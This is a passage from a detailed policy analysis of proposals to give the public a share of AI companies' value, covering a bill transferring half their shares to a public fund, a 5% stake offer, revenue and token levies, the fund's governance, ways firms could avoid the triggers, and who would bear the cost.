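| The fund | $250 billion | $255 billion | $250 billion |
| Earlier private owners | $250 billion | $245 billion | $250 billion |
| New investors | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Whole company | $500 billion | $510 billion | $510 billion |

Raising the money costs the earlier owners $5 billion before the company has spent any of it. They gain only if the company turns the $10 billion into something worth more than $20 billion. If it built a data center worth $15 billion, the project would create $5 billion of value, but the earlier owners would still be $2.5 billion worse off than before.

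Borrowing avoids the problem, because if the company borrowed the $10 billion for the same data center, the fund and the private owners would each gain $2.5 billion. The rule therefore favors companies that can borrow cheaply or pay for investment out of profits. It would be hardest on developers like OpenAI, which rely on selling shares to cover their losses, and might push them into risky amounts of debt.

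Paying staff in shares would also cost private owners more than paying them in cash. They would bear the whole cost of share awards like OpenAI's $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the fund would bear half the cost of the same pay in cash. Young companies often pay in shares because they have little cash.

The matching rule prevents a company from issuing so many cheap shares to its founders that the public's half becomes nearly worthless. A narrower rule could require matching only when the company gave shares away or sold them below market price. The public would then own a slightly smaller percentage after each ordinary sale, but its shares would keep their value.

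### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a person

The payment to the public is a percentage of the fund's value. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,045 for each of 335 million people.

For a half stake in the covered businesses to be worth $7 trillion, the businesses must be worth $14 trillion. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in November, and Anthropic at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Together that is less than a fifth of the total. A half stake in those two companies would support a yearly payment of about $190 a person. The rest of the $1,045 yearly payment would have to come from stakes in chipmakers, cloud companies and the bill's other targets.

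The estimate also depends on the companies keeping their value after the transfer. Investors would have reason to pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. A 10% fall in value would reduce the payment to about $940.

Under the bill, people would receive payments only if Congress passed a further law to release the money. Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus the cost of running the fund, on direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. The $1,000 estimate is based on using the whole amount for direct payments. If half went to housing, each person would receive about $520.

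### Where the cash would come from

A fund that holds shares may have no money to spend. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends, although Roll Call reports that he acknowledged many AI firms are not profitable.

Companies pay the same dividend on each share of a given class, so they would have to pay private owners as much as they paid the fund. To provide $350 billion for the public, they would need to pay $700 billion in total, more than five times Nvidia's operating income in its 2026 fiscal year. If they paid dividends of 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $104 a person.

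The fund might also raise cash by selling shares, although Roll Call reports that it could not. Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of shares, so the commission in charge of the fund would not have to sell, but the bill does not clearly forbid it from choosing to. The bill also directs any "income or gain" from the shares into the fund, and a gain normally comes from a sale. Congress should state in the text whether the commission may sell, since a ban would leave the public with little cash for as long as AI companies reinvested their earnings.

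Selling shares has drawbacks too. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. The stake could still grow in value if the companies grew faster than the fund sold, but the fund would lose the equal vote that Sanders wants. The sales would also be very large, since a $350 billion annual payout is more than 30 times the $11 billion that OpenAI raised in the first part of its latest funding round.

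The commission could instead use its votes to demand dividends. That would work for a profitable chipmaker, but a developer losing money would have to borrow or sell more shares to pay the dividends, and the matching rule would make selling shares expensive.

The federal government already has a paper gain on its stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, whose shares have risen several-fold since the purchase in 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby asks what taxpayers gain from a stake that the government does not intend to sell.

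### Who would vote the public's shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, within the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint seven commissioners for five-year terms with the Senate's consent.

| Seat | Who supplies the list of candidates |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labor | Senate majority leader |
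| Experience with public investment funds | Speaker of the House |
| Experience with AI | Senate majority leader |
| Experience with privacy | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own shares in a covered company, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

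These rules should limit personal corruption, but they would also make it hard to recruit staff. The executive director and other staff could earn no more than a senior federal official, who makes less than $200,000 a year, but they would manage more than three times as much money as the largest existing sovereign wealth fund.

With half the votes, the commission could block a merger, which usually needs a majority of all shares. It might also be able to choose a company's whole board. In most contested elections at American companies, the candidates with the most votes win, and shareholders can vote each share on every seat. If a tenth of the private shares did not vote, the commission would cast 50 votes for every 45 cast by other shareholders and could win every seat. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, so the public could control the whole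 board while owning half the company. Limiting the commission to half the seats would prevent this.

Board seats matter because shareholders do not normally vote on whether to release a model or replace workers. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even if it reduced the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. A director could therefore oppose a product because it would eliminate jobs. High returns are not among the fund's goals, even though the yearly payment depends on the fund's value.

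The government's stake in Intel shows that ownership alone does not protect jobs. Mallaby says Intel has cut about 15% of its workforce since the government bought in. But the stake came without a board seat, so it is a poor test of what the Sanders commission could achieve.

### Owning half of every rival

American Action Forum objects that one owner would have directors at every major AI company. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law, forbids a person from serving on the boards of two competitors. The think tank goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since index funds lawfully own shares in many rival companies. But those funds usually own much less than half of each company and do not fill its board.

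A fund that owns shares in competing AI companies has an incentive to hold back competition between them. Suppose two companies each make $10 billion in profit, and one could cut its prices, raising its own profit to $12 billion and reducing its rival's to $7 billion. Its private owners would want the price cut, but a fund that owned half of both companies would earn less, because their combined profit would fall from $20 billion to $19 billion.

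The commission would have less reason than an ordinary investor to prevent the price cut, because the public would also benefit from cheaper AI and the bill makes fair competition one of its goals. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when all the directors have the same instructions. A director who tries to protect jobs by opposing a price cut might be following those instructions, but the effect on customers would be the same as if the companies had agreed not to compete.

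The think tank also fears that companies would use government directors to keep out new competitors. This is less of a concern under the Sanders bill than it would be if the government held a stake in a single company. The fund would also receive half of any newcomer that grew large enough, so the government would lose little if one AI company replaced another.

### Political pressure and the government's interest in growth

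Politicians could also use the shares for their own purposes. The list system would give congressional leaders a large role, and one party often controls both chambers. The limit of four seats per party would help only if the other three commissioners were genuinely independent. A president could not easily dismiss commissioners, but could pressure the companies in other ways, such as through government contracts.

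Intel again provides evidence. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to encourage them to use Intel's chips. A government that owned half of several AI companies would have a stronger reason to find them customers, and companies outside the fund would suffer.

A government that held shares in AI companies would also have a reason to regulate them lightly. A safety rule that reduced the value of all covered companies by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and reduce the yearly payment by about $105 a person. Voters would notice the smaller checks immediately but might never know which accident the rule had prevented. Axios raised the same concern about a 5% stake in OpenAI, which would give the government a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of the company's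 models.

The government already has some interest in AI companies' growth because it taxes their profits at 21%. With the fund as well, it would have a claim to $60.50 of every $100 in profit taxed at the full rate, made up of $21 in tax and the fund's half of the remaining $79. A 3% revenue tax gives the government a much weaker interest in that growth. Under the Sanders plan, votes would counter the government's interest in growth, since directors with a duty to promote public safety could oppose a release that regulators had allowed.

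The bill forbids the fund from rescuing failing companies. This protects the fund's money, but Congress could still bail the companies out with other money, and would face great pressure to do so if millions of people expected yearly payments from them.

### How Alaska and Norway invest their money

Supporters often compare an AI fund to the oil funds of Alaska and Norway. Both governments invested oil revenue in a broad range of assets, but the Sanders fund would begin with AI shares and apparently keep them.

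| | Sanders fund | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's oil fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Shares in AI companies | Oil revenue | Oil revenue |
| Investments | AI companies | Shares, bonds, property and other assets | Mostly shares and bonds outside Norway |
| Value per resident | About $21,000 | More than $100,000 | Roughly $350,000 |
| Yearly payout | Up to 5% of that year's average value | Up to 5% of average value over five earlier years | About 3% over time |
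| Recipients | Direct payments and public services, as Congress decides | Direct payments and the state budget | The national budget |

Norway invests its sovereign wealth fund abroad so that its savings do not rise and fall with its own economy. It also limits the fund to 10% of the voting shares in any one company, which leaves control with other owners. A country that wanted income from AI without running AI companies could copy Norway by taxing them in cash and investing the money widely.

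The Sanders fund would do the opposite. A collapse in AI shares would reduce the public's payments at the same time as investors lost their savings and AI workers lost their jobs. The payments would also fall quickly. If the fund lost half its value and didn't recover, the following year's payment would fall by half. Under Alaska's five-year average, the first full year at the lower value would reduce the payout by only 10%.

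Concentrating the fund on AI could make sense if it is meant to protect people against losing their jobs to AI. If AI companies take over most of the work people are now paid to do, their shares might rise while other companies struggle. But the fund Sanders proposes would be far smaller per resident than Alaska's or Norway's, so even if it succeeded, it would replace only a small part of most people's wages.

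Alaska's experience also shows that a yearly check can be unreliable. According to the findings in the Sanders bill, the payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The legislature sets the amount each year and has used much of the fund's payout for public services. Congress would face the same choice between checks and services.

### What AI companies have proposed

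OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas meant to start a discussion, proposes a public wealth fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the proposal in full. The fund could invest in AI companies and in the many other businesses that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. This is closer to Alaska's model than to Sanders's. OpenAI did not specify where the initial money would come from, saying that policymakers and AI companies should work that out together.

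In early July, the Financial Times reported a more definite offer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that every leading American AI developer put 5% of its shares into a common fund modeled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion and notes that the report came days after the US government delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model.

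| Proposal | Assumption | Yearly amount per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives 5% | Valuation of $852 billion, 5% payout | About $6 |
| All companies covered by the Sanders bill give 5% | Combined value of $14 trillion, 5% payout | About $104 |
| The same companies give 50% | Combined value of $14 trillion, 5% payout | About $1,045 |
| 3% revenue levy on OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | About $10 |

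Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way to share the profits of AI with the public. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI has another motive and wants to convince investors, before it sells shares on the stock market, that the government will help it win contracts. At a valuation of $852 billion, the company's other owners would recover the cost of giving up 5% if the gift raised OpenAI's value by about $45 billion. The public could still benefit from such a deal, but partly at the expense of competitors without political support.

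Anthropic has been more tentative about public ownership. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offered several policy ideas that "merit further study." Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and sharing company ownership as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, but says the company is less certain about the right answers in that case. For a less severe shock, it proposes expanding unemployment insurance and adding help for workers in the affected industries.

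The 3% revenue levy that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested would bring in cash. In *Tax the Bots*, Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate who campaigned for a basic income, says it could raise billions very quickly. He would use part of the money to fund a basic income. At their third-quarter revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic would together owe about $3.2 billion a year, so Yang is right that the levy would raise billions. Matching the Sanders payment at 3% would take $11.7 trillion in yearly AI revenue.

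Amodei returned to the subject in a June essay. Roll Call quotes him as saying that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. He did not commit Anthropic to paying anything before Congress acted.

A revenue levy produces cash right away. OpenAI would pay about $1.5 billion a year at its current revenue, while a 5% stake would produce nothing to spend until the company paid dividends or the government sold shares. But at OpenAI's November valuation, the stake would be worth about $62 billion, which equals roughly 40 years of levy payments at current revenue. The public would do better with the stake if OpenAI keeps its value, but the levy would be the better deal if it does not.

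### The White House talks

Altman first raised the idea with President Trump in early 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he had been pitching it privately to officials well before Sanders announced his own plan on 2 June. A few days later Trump said a public stake in the companies would be "a beautiful thing." Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%.

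Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Under Bessent's plan, OpenAI's 5% would be worth roughly $580 for each American under 18, and adults, including those who had lost their jobs, would get nothing directly.

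Most of the industry was reluctant. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had not joined the talks. Altman's plan depends on similar gifts from other developers, and a developer that refused would keep the 5% stake its competitors gave away.

The talks appear to have produced no agreement by early December. In July, after more than a year, the Decoder described them as still "conceptual." Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, its directors would have to answer to public shareholders, as well as its early backers, for giving away 5%.

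The administration could also ask for shares in return for something, such as federal funding, which the Financial Express lists among the possible routes alongside targeted taxes and government representatives on company boards. Axios notes that the government has often obtained stakes in exchange for money that companies were originally supposed to get without giving up ownership. The CFR podcast counts 30 announced investments by the Trump administration, worth $26.7 billion in total. Such exchanges are easier to defend as bargains, but OpenAI has plenty of private investors and may not need the government's money.

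### Who should receive the money

Who receives a payment affects how much it can achieve. The table divides the yearly proceeds of two proposals in four ways, based on 6.8 million unemployed people and a cost of $60,000 per public job.

| Recipients | 3% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic ($3.2 billion) | Sanders payout ($350 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Every US resident | About $10 each | About $1,045 each |
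| Everyone unemployed in the US | About $480 each | About $51,000 each |
| People in new public jobs | About 54,000 jobs | About 5.8 million jobs |
| Everyone in the world | About 39 cents each | About $42 each |

Equal payments to residents are simple and don't require anyone to prove a loss. They also fit the argument that everyone inherits the knowledge AI depends on. The law must still define who qualifies. OpenAI's proposal refers to "every citizen," which would exclude more than 20 million people living in the United States. The Sanders bill refers both to "the American people" and to everyone in the country, and leaves the question to Congress. Alaska pays residents who have lived there for a full calendar year and intend to stay.

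If every resident received an equal payment, most of the money would go to people whom AI had not harmed. If two million people lost their jobs to AI, they would receive about 0.6% of the total, and if 50 million did, they would receive about 15%. Targeting payments matters most while job losses are limited, which supports Anthropic's plan to begin with unemployment insurance and consider a basic income only after a much larger shock.

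Aid for workers displaced by AI requires someone to decide which job losses AI caused. The United States created a similar program for people who lost their jobs to imports, but Congress let it lapse for new applicants in 2022. Groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether foreign trade had contributed to the layoffs. Such investigations would be harder for AI, because there is no equivalent of customs records to show when a chatbot has taken over half of a clerk's work.

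The Casar bill avoids those investigations by paying for jobs, which Osmonbekov reports would include elder care and infrastructure work. This would benefit the people who use the services as well as those who get the jobs. But a laid-off 60-year-old accountant may not be able to do construction work, and would be better off with cash.

Public services could also receive the money without a jobs requirement. The findings in the Sanders bill cite a Texas fund that provided nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year. Services can help people with the greatest needs, but the public may find it hard to tell whether it has gained anything. For example, if Congress gave schools $10 billion from an AI fund and cut their ordinary funding by the same amount, the schools would be no better off.

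People abroad would get little from any of these plans. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) focuses on the United States, where the company is based and its model Claude is used most, but describes its principles as global. Anthropic expects each country to choose its own policies, which is of limited help to a poor country with no AI companies to tax and little money to spend.

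Congress could send part of the money abroad without dividing it equally among everyone on Earth. Sending a tenth of the Sanders payout would cost each American about $105 a year and provide about $44 a year for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day.

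## How companies could avoid a trigger and who would bear the cost

A company that stood to lose half its shares, or part of its revenue every year, would look for a way around the law. If it found none, it would try to recover the money from its customers.

### Splitting a business

The Sanders bill would add together the AI receipts of related companies, so a parent could not avoid the trigger by spreading its sales across subsidiaries. The bill takes its definition of related companies from existing tax law. If no parent owns both companies, they generally count as related only if five or fewer people own more than half of each. A listed company with thousands of shareholders has no such group of owners.

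Suppose a publicly traded maker of data center equipment has AI receipts of $190 million and expects to double them next year. It could move half of the business into a new company and give every shareholder stock in the new company. The same people would own both companies, each would have $190 million in receipts next year, and neither would owe anything. Congress could require companies that had separated in the past five years to keep adding their receipts together, although this would also apply to companies that had split for ordinary reasons.

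Japanese companies split up for much smaller rewards. *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2006) studied the 3% value-added tax that Japan introduced in 1989. A company normally owed 3% of its sales, minus the tax it paid on purchases. A company with yearly sales of up to 500 million yen, about $3.3 million, could instead pay a flat 0.6% of sales, because the law assumed purchases made up 80% of sales. If purchases were actually 65% of sales, the company saved up to about $15,000 a year, but it lost the whole saving once its sales passed the limit.

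Onji compared the sizes of about 14,800 companies in corporate groups before and after the tax began, and found that more of them were just below the limit afterwards. The tax had influenced the founding of 10.7% to 12.7% of the new group companies set up between July 1988 and March 1991. Savings of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company were enough to prompt a split. Groups often turned their transport divisions into separate companies, since those could easily operate alone, and one producer of television advertisements split into four. Japan had a rule against such splits, but companies could get around it by changing how they financed and owned the new business.

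The government lost only about $152 million in 1990 to companies splitting up, or 3.4% of the cost of its favorable treatment of small businesses. An AI developer would also be harder to split than a transport division, because all its products may depend on one model. Suppliers and robot makers could split more easily.

### Delaying or relabeling revenue

A company with $198 million in AI receipts in December could ask a customer to postpone a $5 million order until January. The Sanders bill would also let it measure receipts over its own tax year instead of the calendar year. For a growing company, either tactic would delay the trigger by a year at most.

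Relabeling revenue can help a company avoid a trigger for longer. If a developer charges a hospital $2 million to use a model and $1 million for staff to set it up, it could instead bill $500,000 for the model and $2.5 million for the staff. The Sanders bill would probably count both charges, because it covers activities "related to" AI, but a tax on model revenue alone would lose three-quarters of its base.

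The Sanders bill checks for hidden revenue mainly by requiring large buyers to report their AI purchases, but this covers only businesses whose yearly purchases exceed an inflation-adjusted limit, now above $30 million. A developer could earn $300 million from 1,000 customers paying $300,000 each, possibly without any of them having to report. If an invoice describes AI as consulting, the buyer may also leave the purchase out of its report, and the two companies' records will match.

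Evidence from Spain suggests that such records help only if officials use them. A special tax unit there more closely checks the transactions of firms with more than €6 million in revenue. *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, which used financial statements from nearly all Spanish firms for 1999–2007, found a cluster just below that line. On average, those firms had cut their reported revenue by €101,000, or 1.7%, to avoid the closer checks. In the published version, *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) report a stronger response in industries whose sales leave more of a paper trail, and infer that monitoring and good records reinforce each other. The Treasury would therefore need enough staff to compare buyers' reports with sellers' returns, and it should check companies that report receipts well below $200 million as well as those above.

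Paperwork can also give companies a reason to stay below a threshold. Suzuki and Kawakubo studied Japanese manufacturers through several changes to the value-added tax and found that small firms reacted mainly to the cost of complying and much less to the tax rate. A marginal threshold removes the sudden jump in tax, but companies may still cluster below it if they have to file a complicated return as soon as they cross it.

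### The penalty for handing over too few shares

The Sanders bill would penalize underpayment by replacing the 50% rate with 60%. A company with 100 shares would then have to issue 150 new ones instead of 100. Read literally, the text adds this penalty to the original tax, so a company that filed a return but handed over no shares would owe 250 new ones and end up 71% publicly owned, though the intended figure is probably 60%.

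The 60% penalty is too small to deter a company with a doubtful claim to exemption. If its owners comply, they keep 50% of the company. If they refuse, they keep 100% if they win the dispute with the government and 40% if they lose. On average, they gain by refusing whenever their chance of winning is better than one in six.

Existing tax law would weaken the penalty further. The government waives penalties of this kind for taxpayers who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, and it can impose them only on those who have filed a return. A company that denied being an AI business might file nothing. Under the bill, it would then owe a flat $1 million instead of the usual penalty for late returns, which can reach 25% of the tax. Many owners would take that risk with $2 billion in shares at stake.

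Deliberate evasion is a crime, so these weaknesses matter most for companies with an arguable case, and the bill's vague definitions would give many companies one. Congress could require every company with more than, say, $100 million in possible AI receipts to file a return, and apply the 60% rate to any that did not.

### Selling AI inside a bundle

An office software company could reduce what it owes under a tax on AI revenue by combining a $30 subscription and a $20 AI assistant into one $50 product, then attributing $45 of the price to ordinary software. Its taxable revenue would fall from $20 to $5. Accounting standards already require companies to divide the price of a bundle in proportion to what each part would sell for alone, and a tax law could adopt that rule. The rule works poorly for AI that no company sells alone, such as a feature that sorts a user's email, because the company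 has to estimate what the feature would sell for.

The Casar bill's token-based charge handles this problem better because it applies even to an assistant that a company gives away with other software. But if a company used a model only in its own products, the model's tokens would have no market price, and officials would need another way to value them.

Under the Sanders bill's separation rule, the office software business would have to buy its assistant from a separate AI company at a stated price. That price could still understate the full payment if the AI company also accepted customer data or free advertising.

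### Moving abroad

The Sanders bill would treat some AI companies that move abroad as American. This rule would apply when a foreign company took over nearly all of a covered American company's business and the former owners held more than half of the combined company. It would also apply, regardless of who owned the shares, if top management stayed mainly in the United States and the group had at least a quarter of its employees, pay, assets or income there.

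The rule has an exception for groups with substantial business in their new home country. Under the regulations the U.S. Congress bill refers to, a group needs at least a quarter of its employees, pay, assets and income in that country, although the Treasury could raise the percentage. OpenAI could not meet this test by opening an office in Dublin. But if an American robot maker merged into a Japanese manufacturer with large factories in Japan, the new parent could qualify even if the robot maker's former owners held 60% of it. An American subsidiary would still owe half of its own shares. To avoid this, the group would also have to move contracts, staff and technology out of the subsidiary, which could lead to a large bill under ordinary tax law.

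Companies could also leave the United States early. The new rule would apply only to companies that were already covered when they left, so a start-up with $50 million in receipts could leave before it reached the threshold. An older rule would still treat the start-up as American if its former owners kept at least 80% of the new company, but a merger with a large enough foreign partner would bring their share below that level. Founders could avoid both rules by starting their next company in London or Toronto. The bill's definition of a covered company appears to include foreign ones, but the Treasury would struggle to make a foreign company issue shares in violation of its own country's law.

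A cash tax on sales to American customers would be much harder to escape by moving than a tax on equipment, because the customers would stay where they were. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share of AI servers on a country's territory determines how much of the income from that hardware it can tax at source.

Three Tax Foundation analysts also warn, Leddy reports, that the plans of Senators Wyden and Warner to end tax breaks for data centers could drive investment overseas, because neither plan covers facilities outside the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears the same result if governments block data centers. But he predicts that demand is strong enough for companies to build American data centers without subsidies. If he is right about demand, a small tax would not drive most of them away either.

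### Running open-weight models

A customer can avoid a tax on AI companies' sales by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Under the Casar bill, a bank that spent $10 million a year on OpenAI's models would avoid up to $300,000 in tax by switching. It would avoid at most $100,000 if it used the open-weight model to replace clerks, because it would then owe the 2% token charge itself.

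For most customers, these savings are too small to justify running their own model. A business with a $1 million AI bill would avoid at most about $30,000 in tax, which would not pay for one engineer to run the model. The largest buyers have more reason to switch, and everyone would have more reason if the rates rose with unemployment. Officials would find it hard to learn what a company was running on its own machines. *Position* (2026), which argues for a token tax, proposes enforcing it through a three-stage system of audits, but auditors would have far more places to inspect if thousands of businesses ran their own models.

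The Sanders bill would not add a charge to each sale, so customers would have less direct reason to switch. But a developer that rented its computing power and gave its models away would have few receipts, so it could stay below the bill's threshold however widely people used its models.

### Companies that stay small

French labor law provides the best-documented example of companies limiting their growth to avoid a threshold. An employer with 50 or more workers must set up a works council, a safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, and faces higher costs when it dismisses many people at once.

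Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records for all French firms, about 2.2 million a year, and concentrated on manufacturers. The number of firms normally declines with size in a regular mathematical pattern. France has more firms than this pattern predicts just below 50 workers, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer firms than predicted above that size. Garicano and colleagues calculated from these gaps that the legal duties that begin at 50 workers cost large firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor.

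Crossing the threshold raised a firm's costs by only about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage. Yet 12% of firms with 49 workers had exactly 49 again the following year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. The firms clustered just below the threshold included some unusually productive ones, which would probably have grown otherwise.

Garicano and colleagues checked whether the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees came from owners dividing large firms into smaller ones. The drop appeared even among firms that belonged to no group, so splitting could not explain all of it. It was less pronounced when they counted each group as one firm, which suggests that some owners had split their firms.

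"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimated that French labor laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees cost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The 3.4% figure would be a poor guide to the cost of a compensation trigger for AI companies, because it assumes that French wages can fall only part of the way needed to offset the cost of the laws. It also treats the money firms spent on their new duties as a pure loss, whereas the public would receive the money companies paid under a trigger.

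The French evidence shows that even a small cliff can change the size companies grow to. The cliff in the Sanders bill is far larger, but the fastest-growing AI companies would have little time to react to it. A company that triples its sales every year goes from an annual sales rate of $190 million to $200 million in less than three weeks. Clustering just below the threshold is more likely among suppliers and robot makers that grow by 5% or 10% a year.

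### Who would pay a tax on AI sales

The French duties applied to large employers, but workers lost the most, through lower wages and fewer jobs. Small firms gained because they could hire at the lower wages without taking on the duties. Once prices and wages have adjusted, the cost of a tax can fall on very different groups from those legislators intended.

Google and Amazon openly passed digital services taxes on to their customers. Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain and a 5% surcharge in Austria, matching each country's tax rate. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. Before France's 3% tax took effect, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that consumers would bear 55% of the cost, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. A technology industry group that opposed the tax paid for the study.

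A customer whose invoice includes a surcharge may not bear the whole tax. Google sells most advertisements by auction, so an advertiser willing to spend £100 in total may respond to a 2% surcharge by bidding about £98. Google then receives less than before and bears the tax itself. A seller on Amazon cannot reduce its fee by bidding less, but it may absorb the increase if its own customers would refuse to pay more.

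AI companies, like Amazon, mostly charge fixed prices. To keep $100 after a 3% tax on its sales, a developer has to charge $103.09. If competition has already pushed prices close to cost, developers cannot absorb the tax for long, and customers will pay nearly all of it. A developer with high profit margins might pay part of the tax itself to keep its customers. Open-weight models help even customers who never use them, because the option to switch limits how far a developer can raise its prices.

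Business customers would pass some of the cost on to their own customers, and the same value could be taxed more than once. Suppose a software company pays OpenAI $40 for access to a model and sells a research tool based on it to a law firm for $100. The Casar bill covers companies that sell access to models as well as those that develop them, so OpenAI could owe $1.20 and the software company $3, unless the law gave credit for tax already paid, as a value-added tax does.

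In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing tokens only when people use them as consumers. Taxing business use would lead some companies to choose a more expensive way to produce the same thing. The Casar bill would tax business use because its sponsors want to discourage companies from replacing workers. Under a consumer-only tax, a household would pay tax on its chatbot use but a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would not, which is close to the opposite of what the sponsors want.

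At first, a transfer of shares would mainly cost the people who owned the company when investors learned of the plan. The company's customers would pay later if it built less as a result and AI stayed scarcer and more expensive.

### Whether companies would build less

Whether a tax discourages investment depends on how much of it falls on rent, the part of a return above what investors require. Korinek and Lockwood explain that taxing the required part, called the normal return, makes some projects not worth building. Taxing rent does not deter investors, because they would have gone ahead for less.

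In theory, a government can tax rent without measuring it. Under a cash-flow tax, a company deducts the full cost of its investments immediately but cannot deduct interest. At a 50% rate, a company that invests $10 billion owes $5 billion less in tax, or the government pays it $5 billion if it owes no tax. The government later takes half of the proceeds, as a partner who had supplied half of the money would.

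Under the Sanders bill, the government would receive half without supplying any money. The table shows private investors' yearly return on a $10 billion project they finance by buying shares in a company the bill covers. The project pays out once, after a year, and has no other costs.

| Payout | No tax | 50% cash-flow tax | 3% tax on sales | Half the shares transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | 10% | 10% | 6.7% | −45% |
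| $15 billion | 50% | 50% | 45.5% | −25% |
| $22 billion | 120% | 120% | 113.4% | 10% |

If investors require a 10% return, the cash-flow tax stops none of these projects, the sales tax stops the first, and the share transfer stops all but the last, which is barely worth building.

Supporters of the transfer can reply that no tax can undo the investments OpenAI has already made in its current models and Nvidia in its current chips. Korinek and Lockwood's model partly supports this reply. In theory, a single unexpected tax on existing wealth raises money without discouraging anyone from saving or building. But Korinek and Lockwood set such taxes aside as impractical, because critics could call them expropriation and because governments cannot credibly promise to impose them only once. The government will have the same reason to take half of a company's next data center once it is built.

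Investors would take into account the risk that the government might claim part of their returns. Suppose they expect a $10 billion project to pay back $12.5 billion, but fear that the government will take half of that payback. If they think the chance of this is above 40%, they expect to lose money. The Sanders bill would make such fears reasonable, because it would apply to every company that crossed the threshold in future and to every new share that a covered company issued.

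Korinek and Lockwood do favor sovereign wealth funds, but for a different reason. They describe governments using tax revenue to buy shares. A fund that pays the market price gives investors no reason to build less, although the government has to raise the money elsewhere.

Taxing only rent is difficult in practice. A cash-flow tax has to pay companies for their losses, while American law mostly makes them wait to deduct losses until they have profits. High profits that look like rent may also be the reward for taking a risk. Income from existing equipment can look like pure rent too, because the owner would keep running the equipment even if the government took most of that income. Korinek and Lockwood call this income a quasi-rent. Taxing it heavily would discourage companies from replacing the equipment.

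There may also be little rent to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that AI companies can charge a markup equal to 25% of the value added in the industries that use AI for mental work. Without the markup, competition eliminates the lasting surplus, and taxes on robots or corporate profits collect little. Financing large public payments from rent alone would therefore require AI companies to keep a great deal of market power.

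### Taxing all capital or profits instead

A general tax on profits or investment income would remove several of the ways to avoid a trigger described above. Officials would not have to decide which revenue came from AI, so bundling and relabeling would not lower a company's tax. A bank that increased its profits with a free open-weight model would pay more tax, as would OpenAI if it made a profit. Companies would still have reason to move profits abroad, as they do now, but governments already have rules against it.

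Leddy reports that Patel and Gordon of Brookings expect a disproportionate share of AI's gains to keep going to owners of capital, whose income the government already taxes more lightly than wages. Closing that gap would also affect people who grew rich from property or oil, and it would not depend on whether AI turned out as expected. Analysts at ITEP would tax large gains in wealth as they build up, or when the owner passes them to heirs. Such a tax would reach founders whose company had never made a profit, which an ordinary profit tax cannot do.

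The Tax Foundation's analysts also want the same rules for every industry, but they would tax the profits that result from AI and let companies keep deducting the full cost of equipment at once. ITEP would instead change the deductions to put automation on a more equal footing with hiring workers. Korinek and Lockwood's analysis suggests a compromise in which Congress could keep the immediate deductions but end the interest deduction for companies in every industry. Immediate deductions are part of a good tax on economic rent, but companies that borrow can also deduct interest, and the combination can turn the tax on a new investment into a subsidy.

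Those who want a specific charge on AI worry that the main source of tax revenue may disappear. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could collect from wages as a share of everything the economy produces:

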